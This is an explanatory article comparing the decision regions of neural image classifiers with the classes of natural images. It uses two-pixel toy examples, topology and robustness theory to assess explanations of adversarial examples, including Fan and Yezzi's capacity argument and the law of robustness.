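# Neural network decision regions compared with the classes of natural images, and what the differences mean for robustness

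## Image space, decision regions and connectedness

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets using labelled examples. A network assigns a label to any array of pixel values, even one that is not a photograph, so its labels divide the set of all possible arrays into regions, one per label. People also sort pictures, but only pictures of something, and have no opinion on whether random static is closer to a cat or a truck.

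Researchers compare these two divisions because networks fail in ways that people do not. A change too small to see can change a network's label for a photograph from "cat" to "truck", and a network can classify a meaningless pattern with near-certainty. Both failures concern where the regions lie. Describing the regions requires geometry and some topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with pieces and holes regardless of size and distance.

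### Images as points

A colour image stores three brightness values per pixel, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are two standard collections of labelled photographs. The usual input size is 32×32 pixels for CIFAR-10, or 3,072 numbers per image, and 224×224 for ImageNet, or 150,528 numbers. If each number is a coordinate, an image is one point in a space with that many dimensions, and a slight change to the image moves the point slightly. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) scale every coordinate to run from 0 to 1, which makes image space a cube.

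The image space of grey images with only two pixels can be drawn on paper. Let x₁ be the brightness of the left pixel and x₂ that of the right. Image space is then a square with a black corner at (0, 0) and a white corner at (1, 1). An image is "equal" if the two brightnesses differ by at most 0.3, and "unequal" otherwise. The equal images form a diagonal band from the black corner to the white one, covering 51% of the square. The unequal images form two triangles, one on each side of the band. An image that changes gradually from one triangle to the other must pass through the band, because at some moment its two pixels are equally bright.

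Unlike this square, real image space consists almost entirely of images that don't look like anything. Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, treat image space as a grid of whole-number brightnesses from 0 to 255. They point out that a random grid point is unlikely to be a natural image, meaning one that could be a photograph of the world. For 32×32 colour images, the grid has 256 to the power 3,072 points, a number with about 7,400 digits.

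If a camera's automatic exposure always makes the two brightnesses in the two-pixel example sum to 1, its photographs all lie on the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with unequal photographs at both ends and equal ones in the middle. That line is a toy version of the data manifold, the low-dimensional set near which natural images supposedly lie. A classifier must still label every point in the square, including those off the line.

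### Scores, regions and boundaries

For each input, a network computes one score per label, called a logit, and predicts the label with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The network's confidence is the probability of the predicted label.

The simplest classifier for two-pixel images computes each logit as a weighted sum of the brightnesses x₁ and x₂ plus a constant. In one such classifier, the logit for "equal" is always 0 and the logit for "unequal" is 10(x₂ − x₁ − 0.3). The image (0.1, 0.9) gets a logit of 5 for "unequal", so the classifier labels it correctly with 99.3% confidence. Its mirror image (0.9, 0.1) gets a logit of −11, so the classifier wrongly labels it "equal" with 99.998% confidence.

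The decision region of a label is the set of inputs where its logit is higher than all others, and the decision boundary between two labels is the set where their logits tie for the highest. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the boundary in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* as a surface with one dimension fewer than image space. In the square, the boundary is therefore a curve, in this case a straight line along one edge of the band. The classifier labels the band and one triangle correctly but mislabels the other triangle, which is 24.5% of the square.

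Moving or tilting the line does not help, because the difference between two such logits changes at a constant rate along any straight path. If "unequal" has the higher logit at (0, 1) and at (1, 0), it also has the higher logit halfway between them, at plain grey (0.5, 0.5). A straight-line classifier that labels both triangles "unequal" must therefore give part of the band the same label.

Changing the logit for "unequal" to the nonlinear function 10(|x₁ − x₂| − 0.3) fixes this. The boundary becomes two lines, one along each edge of the band, and every image is labelled correctly. Small networks can compute this function, though training may not find it. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, trained networks with one hidden layer (a row of intermediate units between input and output) on a similar two-dimensional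 problem, where one class came in separate pieces. With two hidden units the boundary was roughly a straight line, but three units could produce disconnected regions. The paper also proves that certain narrow networks can never produce disconnected regions.

Each decision region contains a smaller set of inputs that the network labels with high confidence. Salvatore and colleagues require a probability above 90% and call this set the network's perceptual manifold; "high-confidence region" is a plainer name. For the bent classifier, the high-confidence region of "unequal" begins where the brightnesses differ by 0.52. If the multiplier is 100 instead of 10, it begins at about 0.32, although the boundary has not moved. The share of a decision region that is high-confidence therefore depends on the scale of the logits as well as on where the boundary lies.

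### Small changes and robustness

Researchers in this field often measure the size of a change in two ways. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, and the L-infinity size is the largest change to any single coordinate. Changing (0.50, 0.50) to (0.53, 0.46) has an L2 size of 0.05 and an L-infinity size of 0.04. The two sizes can differ much more when an image has many pixels. The usual L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.03, but an attacker who shifts all 3,072 coordinates by that much moves the image an L2 distance of 1.74. In 150,528 dimensions, shifting every coordinate by the same amount moves the image an L2 distance of about 12.

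An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier's label changes but a person's does not. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also says that humans still recognise the picture as part of its original class. This condition matters because changing an image can also change its correct label. Starting from (0.9, 0.1), the shortest route across the bent classifier's boundary has L2 length 0.35, and Fawzi and colleagues note that such a shortest route always meets the boundary at a right angle. The image at the far end is "equal" by the stated rule, so the change of label is correct.

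Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change each image by up to a fixed amount. Researchers cannot try every permitted change, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images that are still labelled correctly after all of them. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these failed.

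The measure also assumes that the true classes lie further apart than the attacker can reach. This is false on the full square, where an attacker with a permitted L-infinity change of 0.05 can flip the label of a little over a quarter of all images even though the bent classifier makes no mistakes. The assumption is much safer for photographs with a limit of 8/255, where people often cannot see the change.

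The standard defence is adversarial training, which repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current network and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. NIST lists it among the three classes of defence that have held up against strong attacks, and notes that it usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images.

### Pieces and holes

A set is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a continuous path inside it. Otherwise it splits into components, which are connected pieces with no path between them inside the set. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) defines a network's region count as the number of components its labelling produces in a chosen part of image space.

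If we change the bent classifier so that it labels every array whose brightnesses sum to more than 1.6 "unequal", the white corner joins the two triangles into a single horseshoe-shaped region. This region is connected but not convex. The straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) still leaves the region where it crosses the band, but a path through the white corner stays inside.

Altering the black corner too, wherever the sum falls below 0.4, closes the horseshoe into a frame around an island of "equal". The horseshoe was simply connected, meaning that it was connected and every loop in it could shrink to a point without leaving it. The frame is still connected but not simply connected, because a loop around the island cannot shrink to a point without crossing the island. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, use an equivalent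 test, whether one can fill a loop with a disc that stays inside the region.

Betti numbers are counts of a region's topological features. The first, b₀, is the number of connected components, b₁ is the number of independent loops around holes, and b₂ is the number of enclosed hollows.

| Set in the two-pixel square | b₀ | b₁ |
|---|---|---|
| "Equal" band | 1 | 0 |
| "Unequal", two triangles | 2 | 0 |
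| "Unequal" with the white corner added | 1 | 0 |
| "Unequal" with both corners added | 1 | 1 |

*Topology of deep neural networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) gives examples of sets in three dimensions, including a hollow sphere, with counts (1, 0, 1), and the surface of a ring doughnut, with counts (1, 2, 1). The doughnut's surface has two independent loops, one the long way round and one through the hole.

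Whether a set can separate a space into pieces depends on the set's dimension. A wall can divide a room, but a taut wire cannot, because one can walk around it. A loop of string around the wire, however, cannot shrink to a point. Swaminathan and Akgün state more generally that removing a flat set with two dimensions fewer than the space leaves a space that is connected but not simply connected. To separate an n-dimensional space, a set must have dimension at least n − 1.

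The equal photographs of the two-pixel camera occupy a short stretch of line in the middle of the square. A path that stays on the line must cross this stretch to get from the unequal photographs on one side to those on the other, but a path through the rest of the square can go around it. If natural images are thin in image space, then whether a network's region for "cat" is connected depends largely on how the network labels arrays that no camera would produce.

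### Equivalence and gluing

Some of the literature describes how people divide images into classes by asking which images count as the same. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2025) sets out the three conditions that a rule for sameness must meet to be an equivalence relation: each thing matches itself, if A matches B then B matches A, and if A matches B and B matches C then A matches C. "Looks identical to a person" fails the third condition, because a long chain of invisible changes can add up to a visible one. "Reachable by a chain of harmless edits" meets all three, provided that each edit can be undone by another harmless edit.

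Things that match one another form an equivalence class. Shrinking every class to a single point gives the quotient space. This amounts to gluing matching points together, as when the two ends of a strip of paper are glued to make a loop. In the two-pixel square, if the harmless edit is to brighten or darken both pixels by the same amount, every diagonal line of images with the same difference x₂ − x₁ collapses to one point. The square becomes a segment from −1 to 1, with "equal" in the middle and "unequal" at both ends. If mirror images also count as the same, the segment folds at 0, which lays one "unequal" end on top of the other and makes them one piece. The number of pieces in a human class can therefore depend on which edits we call harmless.

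Fan and Yezzi propose, as a hypothetical model, that natural images form a quotient space. Two images belong to the same equivalence class if non-destructive operations, such as filters, can turn one into the other. In this model, a category like "dog" contains many equivalence classes with no natural path between them.

### Four ways for the divisions to differ

With these terms, a network's division of image space can depart from the human one in four ways.

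1. It joins pieces that are separate. The horseshoe does this by running a bridge between the triangles through the white corner.
2. It splits a piece that is whole. A strip of "unequal" laid across the band would cut "equal" into a dim part and a bright part. (In the flat square, this strip also joins the two triangles. A strip with some third label would cut without joining.)
3. Its region is far larger than the class. The equal photographs form a segment 0.42 long with no area, while the decision region for "equal" covers half the square. Part of this excess is unavoidable, because a classifier without a "none of these" label has to share out all of image space. High confidence throughout the excess is avoidable.
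4. Its boundary runs too close to the images. Suppose a classifier labels the band correctly but also gives the label "equal" to every array whose brightnesses sum to more than 1.01. The photograph (0.1, 0.9) is still "unequal", but (0.106, 0.906) is "equal", and no person would see the difference.

The first two are topological: they would survive any stretching of the square. The last two are geometric and depend on size and distance.

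Either kind can occur without the other. The horseshoe has the wrong number of pieces, yet an attacker must change at least one pixel by 0.3 to reach its bridge from any photograph. The classifier in the fourth item has the right topology, with "equal" in one piece and "unequal" in two, yet every unequal photograph lies within about 0.005 of the boundary. Both classifiers label every photograph correctly, so ordinary test accuracy cannot distinguish them. Swaminathan and Akgün point out that a real network's boundary can also pass close to natural images while the region stays connected.

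Adversarial examples are by definition cases of the fourth mismatch, but researchers disagree about what causes it. Fan and Yezzi attribute much of it to the first mismatch, because a network that cannot divide image space into disconnected regions has to connect separate pieces, and the connections pass through areas where its classification is uncertain. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to the third, arguing that a region that fills nearly all of image space must come close to every image.

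## The argument from limited capacity

Fan and Yezzi attribute adversarial examples to the limited capacity of neural networks. Capacity is a loose term for how complicated a function a network of a given size can represent. Their argument has four steps.

1. Natural images are sparse in image space, and they become sparser as resolution grows, because the number of possible arrays rises faster than the number of natural ones.
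2. The natural images of one category, such as "dog", come in separate pieces, which are the equivalence classes of their quotient-space model.
3. Networks tend to produce connected regions, a finding that Fan and Yezzi take from Fawzi and colleagues. Networks draw smooth boundaries well, but they cannot easily "slice the space and glue separate pieces together". To give all dogs one label, a network bends its boundary into bridges between the pieces, through areas where no training image indicates the right label.
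4. A network with a fixed architecture can only bend its boundary so far, so some training images end up on the wrong side.

In this account, a natural class consists of disconnected parts, which the network joins into a connected region by adding bridges between them. A bridge labelled "dog" may pass close to a photograph of a cat, and a small change to the photograph can then move it onto the bridge, so that the network labels it "dog".

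Fan and Yezzi illustrate the problem with even and odd numbers, which alternate along the number line. They write that decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no tests, handle such separated classes better than networks do. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because both must grow with the range of numbers they cover. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged) needs about one unit per switch between even and odd, and a tree that tests whether the number exceeds a threshold needs about one test per switch. A large enough network or tree can therefore handle any fixed range, but not the whole number line.

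Two steps in the argument also have gaps. First, images can be sparse without forming separate pieces. The two-pixel camera's photographs take up none of the square's area, yet they form one unbroken line. Second, a bridge does harm only if it passes near a photograph, and the bridge through the white corner of the square did not.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Fan and Yezzi tested their account in three ways. They first added an eleventh category of random noise to the training data, to mark part of image space as belonging to none of the ten real categories. They repeated this with twelve different subsets of the training images and averaged each result over 50 runs. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose in eleven of the twelve cases, by between 0.2 and 4.7 percentage points. Adding a category of solid-colour images lowered accuracy. The experiment has little bearing on robustness, because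 it measured accuracy only on unmodified images and because random noise lies far from any photograph, whereas adversarial examples lie very close to one.

In the second experiment, which is directly relevant to this argument, Fan and Yezzi removed the training images that the network consistently misclassified during training, which they call illusive samples, and trained again. After 50 epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy against an attacker who could change each coordinate by up to 0.05 rose from 13.28% to 21.88%. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 90.53% to 88.91%. Their full results under attack, in per cent and averaged over 20 runs, are as follows.

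| Largest change per coordinate | All images, 6 epochs | Hard images removed, 6 epochs | All images, 50 epochs | Hard images removed, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 45.47 | 48.39 | 39.03 | 48.50 |
| 0.05 | 11.16 | 13.87 | 13.28 | 21.88 |
| 0.1 | 9.34 | 11.31 | 10.75 | 14.35 |
| 0.3 | 10.84 | 11.74 | 10.37 | 10.40 |

Removal helped in every row, but the attack, which Fan and Yezzi do not name, was probably weak. A strong attack normally drives an undefended network's accuracy close to 0%, but most of these figures are near 10%, the rate expected from random guessing among ten categories. In the six-epoch columns, the network also did better against changes of 0.3 than against changes of 0.1. A thorough attack could not have done worse under the larger limit, which permits every change that the smaller one does. These figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the true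 value behind 21.88% could be close to zero.

Li, Fan and colleagues repeated the test with a better design in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020). They trained ten shallow networks and marked an image as illusive if all ten always misclassified it. Then they trained a deeper network on three versions of CIFAR-10: the full set, one without the illusive images, and one without an equal number of randomly chosen images. The network trained without the illusive images did best under attack, so the benefit does not come from the smaller training set.

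Li and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step and shifts every pixel by the full permitted amount in whichever direction raises the network's error. They call it weak and explain that strong attacks might erase the contrast between classifiers. This is a serious limitation, because if a difference disappears under a stronger attack, removing the images made errors harder to find in one step without moving the boundary far from the photographs. They also describe their evidence as indirect, because nobody can locate the supposed bridges in so many dimensions. When they let a classifier use several clusters per category, which should have made bridges unnecessary, it put almost all the images of each category into one cluster.

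In the third experiment, Fan and Yezzi gave consistently misclassified images new labels, trained a separate classifier on them, and used a look-up table to translate the new labels back into the original ten. They estimate that this could raise test accuracy by 3%. But someone has to identify the hard test images in advance so that each image goes to the right classifier. Knowing that the main network will probably get an image wrong rules out its answer, so part of the gain comes from information that no real user has. Fan and Yezzi present the method as a proof of concept and do not report its accuracy under attack.

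### Whether networks are short of capacity

The argument works only if networks are too small for their task. In one sense, no task is too complicated for a large enough network. By the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function on the image cube and any positive tolerance, a network with a single hidden layer and enough hidden units can match the function to within that tolerance at every point of the cube.

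Labels change abruptly at a boundary, but the scores behind them can be continuous, and a continuous score can separate the classes. Suppose that every cat photograph is at least a distance 2r from every photograph of something else. For any image, let a be the distance to the nearest cat photograph and b the distance to the nearest non-cat photograph. The score (b − a)/(a + b) is continuous, and it equals 1 on every cat photograph and −1 on every non-cat photograph. A network that matches this score closely enough correctly labels all the photographs and everything within almost r of them, however many separate pieces the set of cat photographs has.

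The theorem sets no practical limit on how many hidden units are needed, and it does not guarantee that training will find the right weights. Some narrow networks cannot produce disconnected regions at all. Fan and Yezzi accept the theorem, but their claim is about networks with a given architecture, so the issue is whether the networks people use are too small.

Large networks don't seem to lack the capacity to represent a class whose images form separate groups. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that large networks can memorise many wrong labels without a higher test error, as Paleka and Sanyal (2022) recount in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. To fit a wrong label, a network has to give the area around a single image a different label from the images surrounding it. A network that can do this many times should easily be able to fit a few separate groups of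 dog images. Li and colleagues partly concede this. They used shallow networks to find the illusive images because deep ones can easily classify most or all of the training set correctly.

Small networks do run out of capacity. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks with eight hidden layers on CIFAR-10. Networks with 256 or more units per layer reached 99% accuracy on their training images within 400 epochs, but the network with 128 did not. That network had about half a million weights, whereas standard image classifiers have tens of millions.

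### Discontinuous or merely steep

In the web essay *Inherent limitations in neural nets*, Badger claims that every image a network classifies must have an adversarial example, whatever the network's design, which would make capacity irrelevant. Badger starts from the theorem that no continuous function can match the points of a plane one-to-one with the points of a line. A network turns an image with many coordinates into a single number, the training cost, which measures the network's error. Badger concludes that this map must be discontinuous everywhere, so arbitrarily small changes to an image can have large effects.

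The theorem applies only to one-to-one maps, and networks are many-to-one. The essay contains a counterexample, the function x₁ + x₂, which can be continuous because it gives every image along a diagonal line the same value. Badger replies that the cost differs from image to image, which makes the network one-to-one during training. But the cost is a continuous function of the pixels, so by the same theorem it cannot be one-to-one. A finite set of training images may well have different costs, but that is not evidence that the infinitely many points between them do.

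Standard networks chain together continuous operations, so a small enough change to an image always has a small effect on the logits. Adversarial examples show that the logits can still be steep. Steepness is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in a function's output to the distance its input moves. The two-pixel classifier with logit 10(|x₁ − x₂| − 0.3) has a Lipschitz constant of about 14.

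### The law of robustness

Steepness allows a better version of the capacity argument. Fitting the training data may be easy while fitting it smoothly is expensive. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result of this kind. Take n training examples in d dimensions, with labels between −1 and 1 that contain random noise of variance σ². If a function with p adjustable parameters achieves a mean squared error on the training data that is lower than σ² by an amount ε, then with high probability

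Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Merely fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a moderate Lipschitz constant takes about nd.

The proof supposes that the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and considers one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. Because of a property of the data called isoperimetry, in many dimensions a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value at almost every input. So either the inputs where the function equals +1 or those where it equals −1 have a probability of at most roughly e^(−d/L²). The function fits the data only if about n/2 of the inputs fall in this rarer set, and the chance of that is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent about e^p appreciably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives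 the law.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound is close to the best possible. A function with n(d + 1) parameters can store every training image and put a smooth bump of the right sign around each, which fits all the labels with a moderate Lipschitz constant. This is consistent with Fan and Yezzi's picture, because a large enough function can give each image its own separate region and still be robust.

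CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, so nd is 153.6 million. The widely used WideResNet-28-10 has 36.5 million parameters, about a quarter of that. The square root of 153.6/36.5 is about 2.05, so under the law, the Lipschitz constant of a network of this size is at least about 2, up to constants and logarithms.

A classifier that fitted its labels with a Lipschitz constant of 2 would be far more robust than any real one. The theorem's standard examples have inputs of size about 1, so we scale the image cube to give its longest diagonal length 1. Changing every coordinate by 8/255 of its range then moves an image by about 0.03, which changes the output by at most about 0.06. Moving from a score of 1 to the boundary at 0 takes a change of 1. The theorem's constants weaken the bound further. One version has a factor of 10,000 in the denominator under the square root, which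 by itself reduces the bound from 2 to 0.02. The law therefore does not show that a network of this size must be as fragile as real ones are.

The pixel count probably also overstates d. If photographs lie near a data manifold, their effective dimension, the number of directions in which they vary, may be much smaller. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with the effective dimension in place of d, and they cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about 40 for ImageNet. With 40 dimensions, the CIFAR-10 calculation gives 0.23 instead of 2, and the network has 18 times as many parameters as the law requires.

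Bubeck and Sellke's best-known prediction also depends on the choice of dimension. They suggest that a robust ImageNet classifier needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. With 14 million images, that prediction implies an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000. The estimate of 40 that they cite would give about 560 million parameters, which existing networks already had. They call the discussion highly speculative and warn that a manifold's size also affects its effective dimension.

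The theorem has several other conditions:

- The labels must be noisy, and the network must fit them more closely than the noise allows an honest prediction to do. Without noise, a small and smooth function might fit perfectly.
- The data must satisfy isoperimetry or be a mixture of groups that do. Nobody has established this for photographs.
- The weights must not be enormous. Bubeck and Sellke construct networks with three layers and unlimited weights that break the law. For two layers the condition is unnecessary: Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the law for ReLU networks with weights of any size, up to a logarithmic factor.
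- The output is a number scored by squared error, whereas a classifier outputs a label.

von Berg and colleagues deal with the last condition. They point out that the Lipschitz constant of a score is a poor guide to a classifier, because multiplying the score by 100 makes it a hundred times steeper without moving the boundary. They use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead. Under similar assumptions, they prove that a classifier that fits noisy labels has an average distance of at most about √(p/nd), so a large distance again requires about nd parameters.

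They also measured this distance, by increasing the size of an attack until the label changed. The distance grew with width for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, and for convolutional networks too. This agrees with the law, but test accuracy also rose with width, so the experiment does not isolate capacity as the cause. The fully connected networks classified only about half of the test images correctly.

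The law makes capacity relevant to robustness, but it gives little support to Fan and Yezzi's mechanism. The proof does not involve separate pieces or bridges, and a shortage of parameters would make the function steep even if every natural class were connected.

### Wrong labels and adversarial risk

The noise condition suggests a different reading of the removal experiment. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) reports wrongly labelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ordinary training fits these wrong labels. Adversarially trained networks are more robust, and they fail to fit some of the wrong labels. They also misclassify some correctly labelled images that look unusual for their class.

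Fan and Yezzi's illusive images are probably much the same mixture of mislabelled and odd-looking pictures. They argue that a network misplaces such images because it has too little capacity. Sanyal and colleagues argue that an ordinary network has enough capacity to fit them, and that fitting them is the problem. Removing the images should help if either explanation is right.

The results in the table above slightly favour the second account. Against changes of 0.01, the accuracy of the network trained on all the images fell from 45.47% to 39.03% between the sixth epoch and the fiftieth, while that of the network trained without the hard images stayed at about 48.4%. This would be expected if the first network memorised the hard images later in training and became less robust as a result. The evidence is only suggestive, because the other rows do not show the same fall and the attack was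 weak.

Sanyal and colleagues also prove that fitting wrong labels can by itself make a classifier less robust. Suppose a limited number of small balls cover much of the data, and each contains images of only one class. Given enough training images, every ball will contain at least one with a wrong label. If a classifier fits that label, an attacker can cause an error on any image in the ball by changing it into the mislabeled one.

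Paleka and Sanyal removed the assumptions about the balls. Their theorem covers any data in a bounded region and any classifier that fits the noisy labels, and it guarantees that at least a quarter of inputs are vulnerable once the training set is large enough. The required size depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the data. For MNIST with a permitted change of 0.2, treating the data as filling the whole cube, they estimate that it takes about 10^784 training images, far more than the 60,000 MNIST has.

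A much stronger theorem would need further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal show that for points spread evenly over a sphere, a classifier can fit 1.01^d examples (about 19 trillion for d = 3,072), wrong labels included, and remain robust almost everywhere. It can confine each error to a tiny spot around the mislabelled point.

Errors are less confined in trained networks. In the CIFAR-10 results that Paleka and Sanyal analyse, flipping 10% of the training labels produced 80% error under attack, with a perturbation limit of only 0.004. They attribute the gap between theorem and experiment to properties of the data and to inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training procedure to prefer some solutions over others. They also found that human labelling mistakes do less damage than the same number of random ones, so experiments with flipped labels overstate the effect of errors in ordinary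 datasets. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows theoretically that fitting noise can greatly increase adversarial risk even when the true function is robust and ordinary test error stays low.

Sanyal and colleagues report that removing wrong labels does not by itself make a network robust. In tests on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories, they did get higher robust accuracy by training with finer labels, such as separate labels for different breeds of dog. This resembles Fan and Yezzi's relabelling experiment but needs no advance knowledge of the test images. If the class "dog" is made of separate pieces, a network trained with finer labels would not have to join them. The result also fits Sanyal and colleagues' own explanation, that finer labels make the network learn more meaningful features.

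## Whether natural image classes come in separate pieces

Fan and Yezzi do not test the limited-capacity argument's assumption that a class such as "dog" consists of separate pieces. Whether it is true depends partly on what puts two images in the same class.

### Chains of invisible changes

The rule that two images belong together if people cannot tell them apart is not an equivalence relation, because invisible changes add up. For example, moving every coordinate of a cat photograph one brightness level at a time towards its value in a dog photograph turns the first photograph into the second in at most 255 steps. Nobody would notice a single step, which changes each coordinate by at most 1/255 of its range, an eighth of the usual attack limit for CIFAR-10.

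A photo of a cat can be blended into a photo of a dog through a chain of images, each indistinguishable from the next. If indistinguishable images always belong to the same class, then the cat and the dog share a class, along with every other pixel array of that size. Halfway along the chain, however, the picture is a double exposure that few people would confidently call a cat or a dog. A workable definition of a class has to break the chain somewhere around there.

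### Labels, transformations and densities

One option is to define the class "cat" as every image that at least 90% of viewers call a cat. A chain of gradually changing images then leaves the class at the step where agreement drops below 90%. The number of separate pieces in the class depends on the threshold, because a chain between two cat photographs may pass through images that only 80% of viewers call a cat.

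The answer also depends on whether the images must be natural. If any array of pixels is allowed, most classes are probably in one piece. For example, one cat photograph can be turned gradually into another by shrinking the first into the left half of the frame, fading in a small copy of the second on the right, fading out the first and enlarging the second. Every image along the way contains a recognisable cat.

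Another option is to fix a list of harmless edits and place two images in the same piece if those edits can turn one into the other. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, build image collections this way. Their version of dSprites contains 64×64 drawings of a square, an ellipse and a heart in varying sizes, orientations and positions. Sliding, rotating and resizing can turn any heart into any other heart but never into a square or an ellipse, so the collection has three pieces. Their version of COIL-20 has 20 pieces, one for each object. As in the two-pixel square, a longer list of edits can mean fewer pieces. If outlines could also bend, all three dSprites shapes would merge into one piece. Similarly, allowing changes of pose, lighting and viewpoint gives roughly one piece per dog, and also allowing changes of body shape and coat merges many of those pieces.

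A connected piece of an image class need not be simply connected. Koulakis and Seibold describe each dSprites class as having three directions that run between fixed ends and one, orientation, that returns to its starting point. Rotating the heart through a full turn traces a loop that cannot shrink to a point within the class, so the class has first Betti number b₁ = 1.

The remaining option is to define a class by probability. The support of a probability distribution is, roughly, the set of all images that can occur. This set is too broad for real photographs, because sensor noise gives almost every array of pixel values some tiny probability. Including only images whose probability density is above a threshold is more useful, but the number of pieces can again depend on the threshold.

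In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to estimate this density for ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels. Two networks trained on separate halves of the data gave nearly the same densities once each half had 100,000 images. The density hardly depends on an image's brightness, and it rises as contrast falls. Fading any photograph to plain grey and then bringing up any other from the grey therefore keeps the density high throughout. By this definition, natural images as a whole form one piece.

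For most pairs of photographs, blending them directly lowers the density sharply from the start, because two superimposed photographs do not look like a photograph. Densely textured images are an exception, and their blends have slightly higher density. The set is therefore connected but not convex, like the horseshoe in the two-pixel square.

The route through grey doesn't settle whether the class "cat" is connected, because a plain grey image does not contain a cat. High density also doesn't mean that an image is common. Density is probability per unit of volume, and plain images can have a high density because they take up little volume. Guth and colleagues have no guarantee that their density estimates are accurate away from the data.

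### What dimension can show

Much of the research on the shape of image data measures its dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates this dimension from the distances between neighbouring images. In a set of dimension d, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like r to the power d, so when d is large, an image's nearest neighbours all lie at similar distances.

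1. Find the k nearest neighbours of each image.
2. Take the logarithm of the ratio between the distance to the k-th neighbour and the distance to each closer one.
3. Average these logarithms over all neighbours and images, and divide 1 by the result.

If every image had neighbours at distances 9, 9.5 and 10, the estimate would be 12.8. With distances of 2, 5 and 10, it would be 0.9.

With k between 3 and 20, Pope and colleagues estimated dimensions of 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, all far below the number of pixel coordinates. They checked the method on artificial images from a generator with only 10 free inputs, and the estimates converged to around 10.

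The check does not cover larger dimensions. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show that this method and a closely related one underestimate the true dimension, and that the error grows drastically as the dimension rises. Different methods also disagree. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applies eight methods to 698 pictures of a sculpted face that differ only in camera position and lighting, so the dimension should be 3. The estimates range from 3.5 to 25.7 for these pictures and from 7.9 to 84.7 for handwritten 1s from MNIST.

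The set of natural images may not have a single dimension. Guth and colleagues measured dimension separately around each image and found that, over a wide range of scales, some photographs had low-dimensional neighbourhoods while others had neighbourhoods that extended in nearly all 4,096 directions.

Even a perfect estimate of dimension would not show how many pieces a class has, because one line and a hundred separate lines both have dimension 1. The test in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) has the same limitation. A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of some dimension d up close. Its reach is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the manifold has a single nearest point on it, so a manifold that bends sharply or nearly touches itself has a small reach.

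The user of the test chooses a dimension, a maximum volume, a minimum reach and a permitted error. The algorithm then uses random samples to report either that some manifold roughly within these limits fits the data or that no manifold within somewhat stricter limits does. The user also sets the probability that this result is correct.

A manifold in this sense may have several pieces. They must be at least twice the reach apart, since a point midway between two pieces has a nearest point on each. Passing the test would therefore not show whether photographs form one piece or thousands. The test is also impractical for photographs because at dimension 26, halving the reach can multiply the number of samples needed by 2²⁶, or about 67 million, even though that number does not depend on the number of pixels.

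### Small patches

Researchers have directly worked out the topology of only very small patches of natural images. The mathematician Gunnar Carlsson and colleagues cut photographs into patches of 3×3 pixels, discarded those with little contrast and treated each remaining patch as a point in nine dimensions. They kept the points in the densest areas and joined those closer than a chosen distance. As they increased this distance, they recorded which pieces and loops persisted. A feature that persists over a wide range of distances probably belongs to the underlying shape.

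The shape was a Klein bottle, according to Science News' *The squint method of data analysis*. A Klein bottle is the surface made by gluing the two ends of a tube together with one end reversed. Two angles describe a typical patch. One is the direction in which its brightness varies, and the other is the mix between a ramp from dark to light and a line through the middle. The tube's end is reversed because rotating a patch by half a turn reverses a ramp but leaves a line unchanged.

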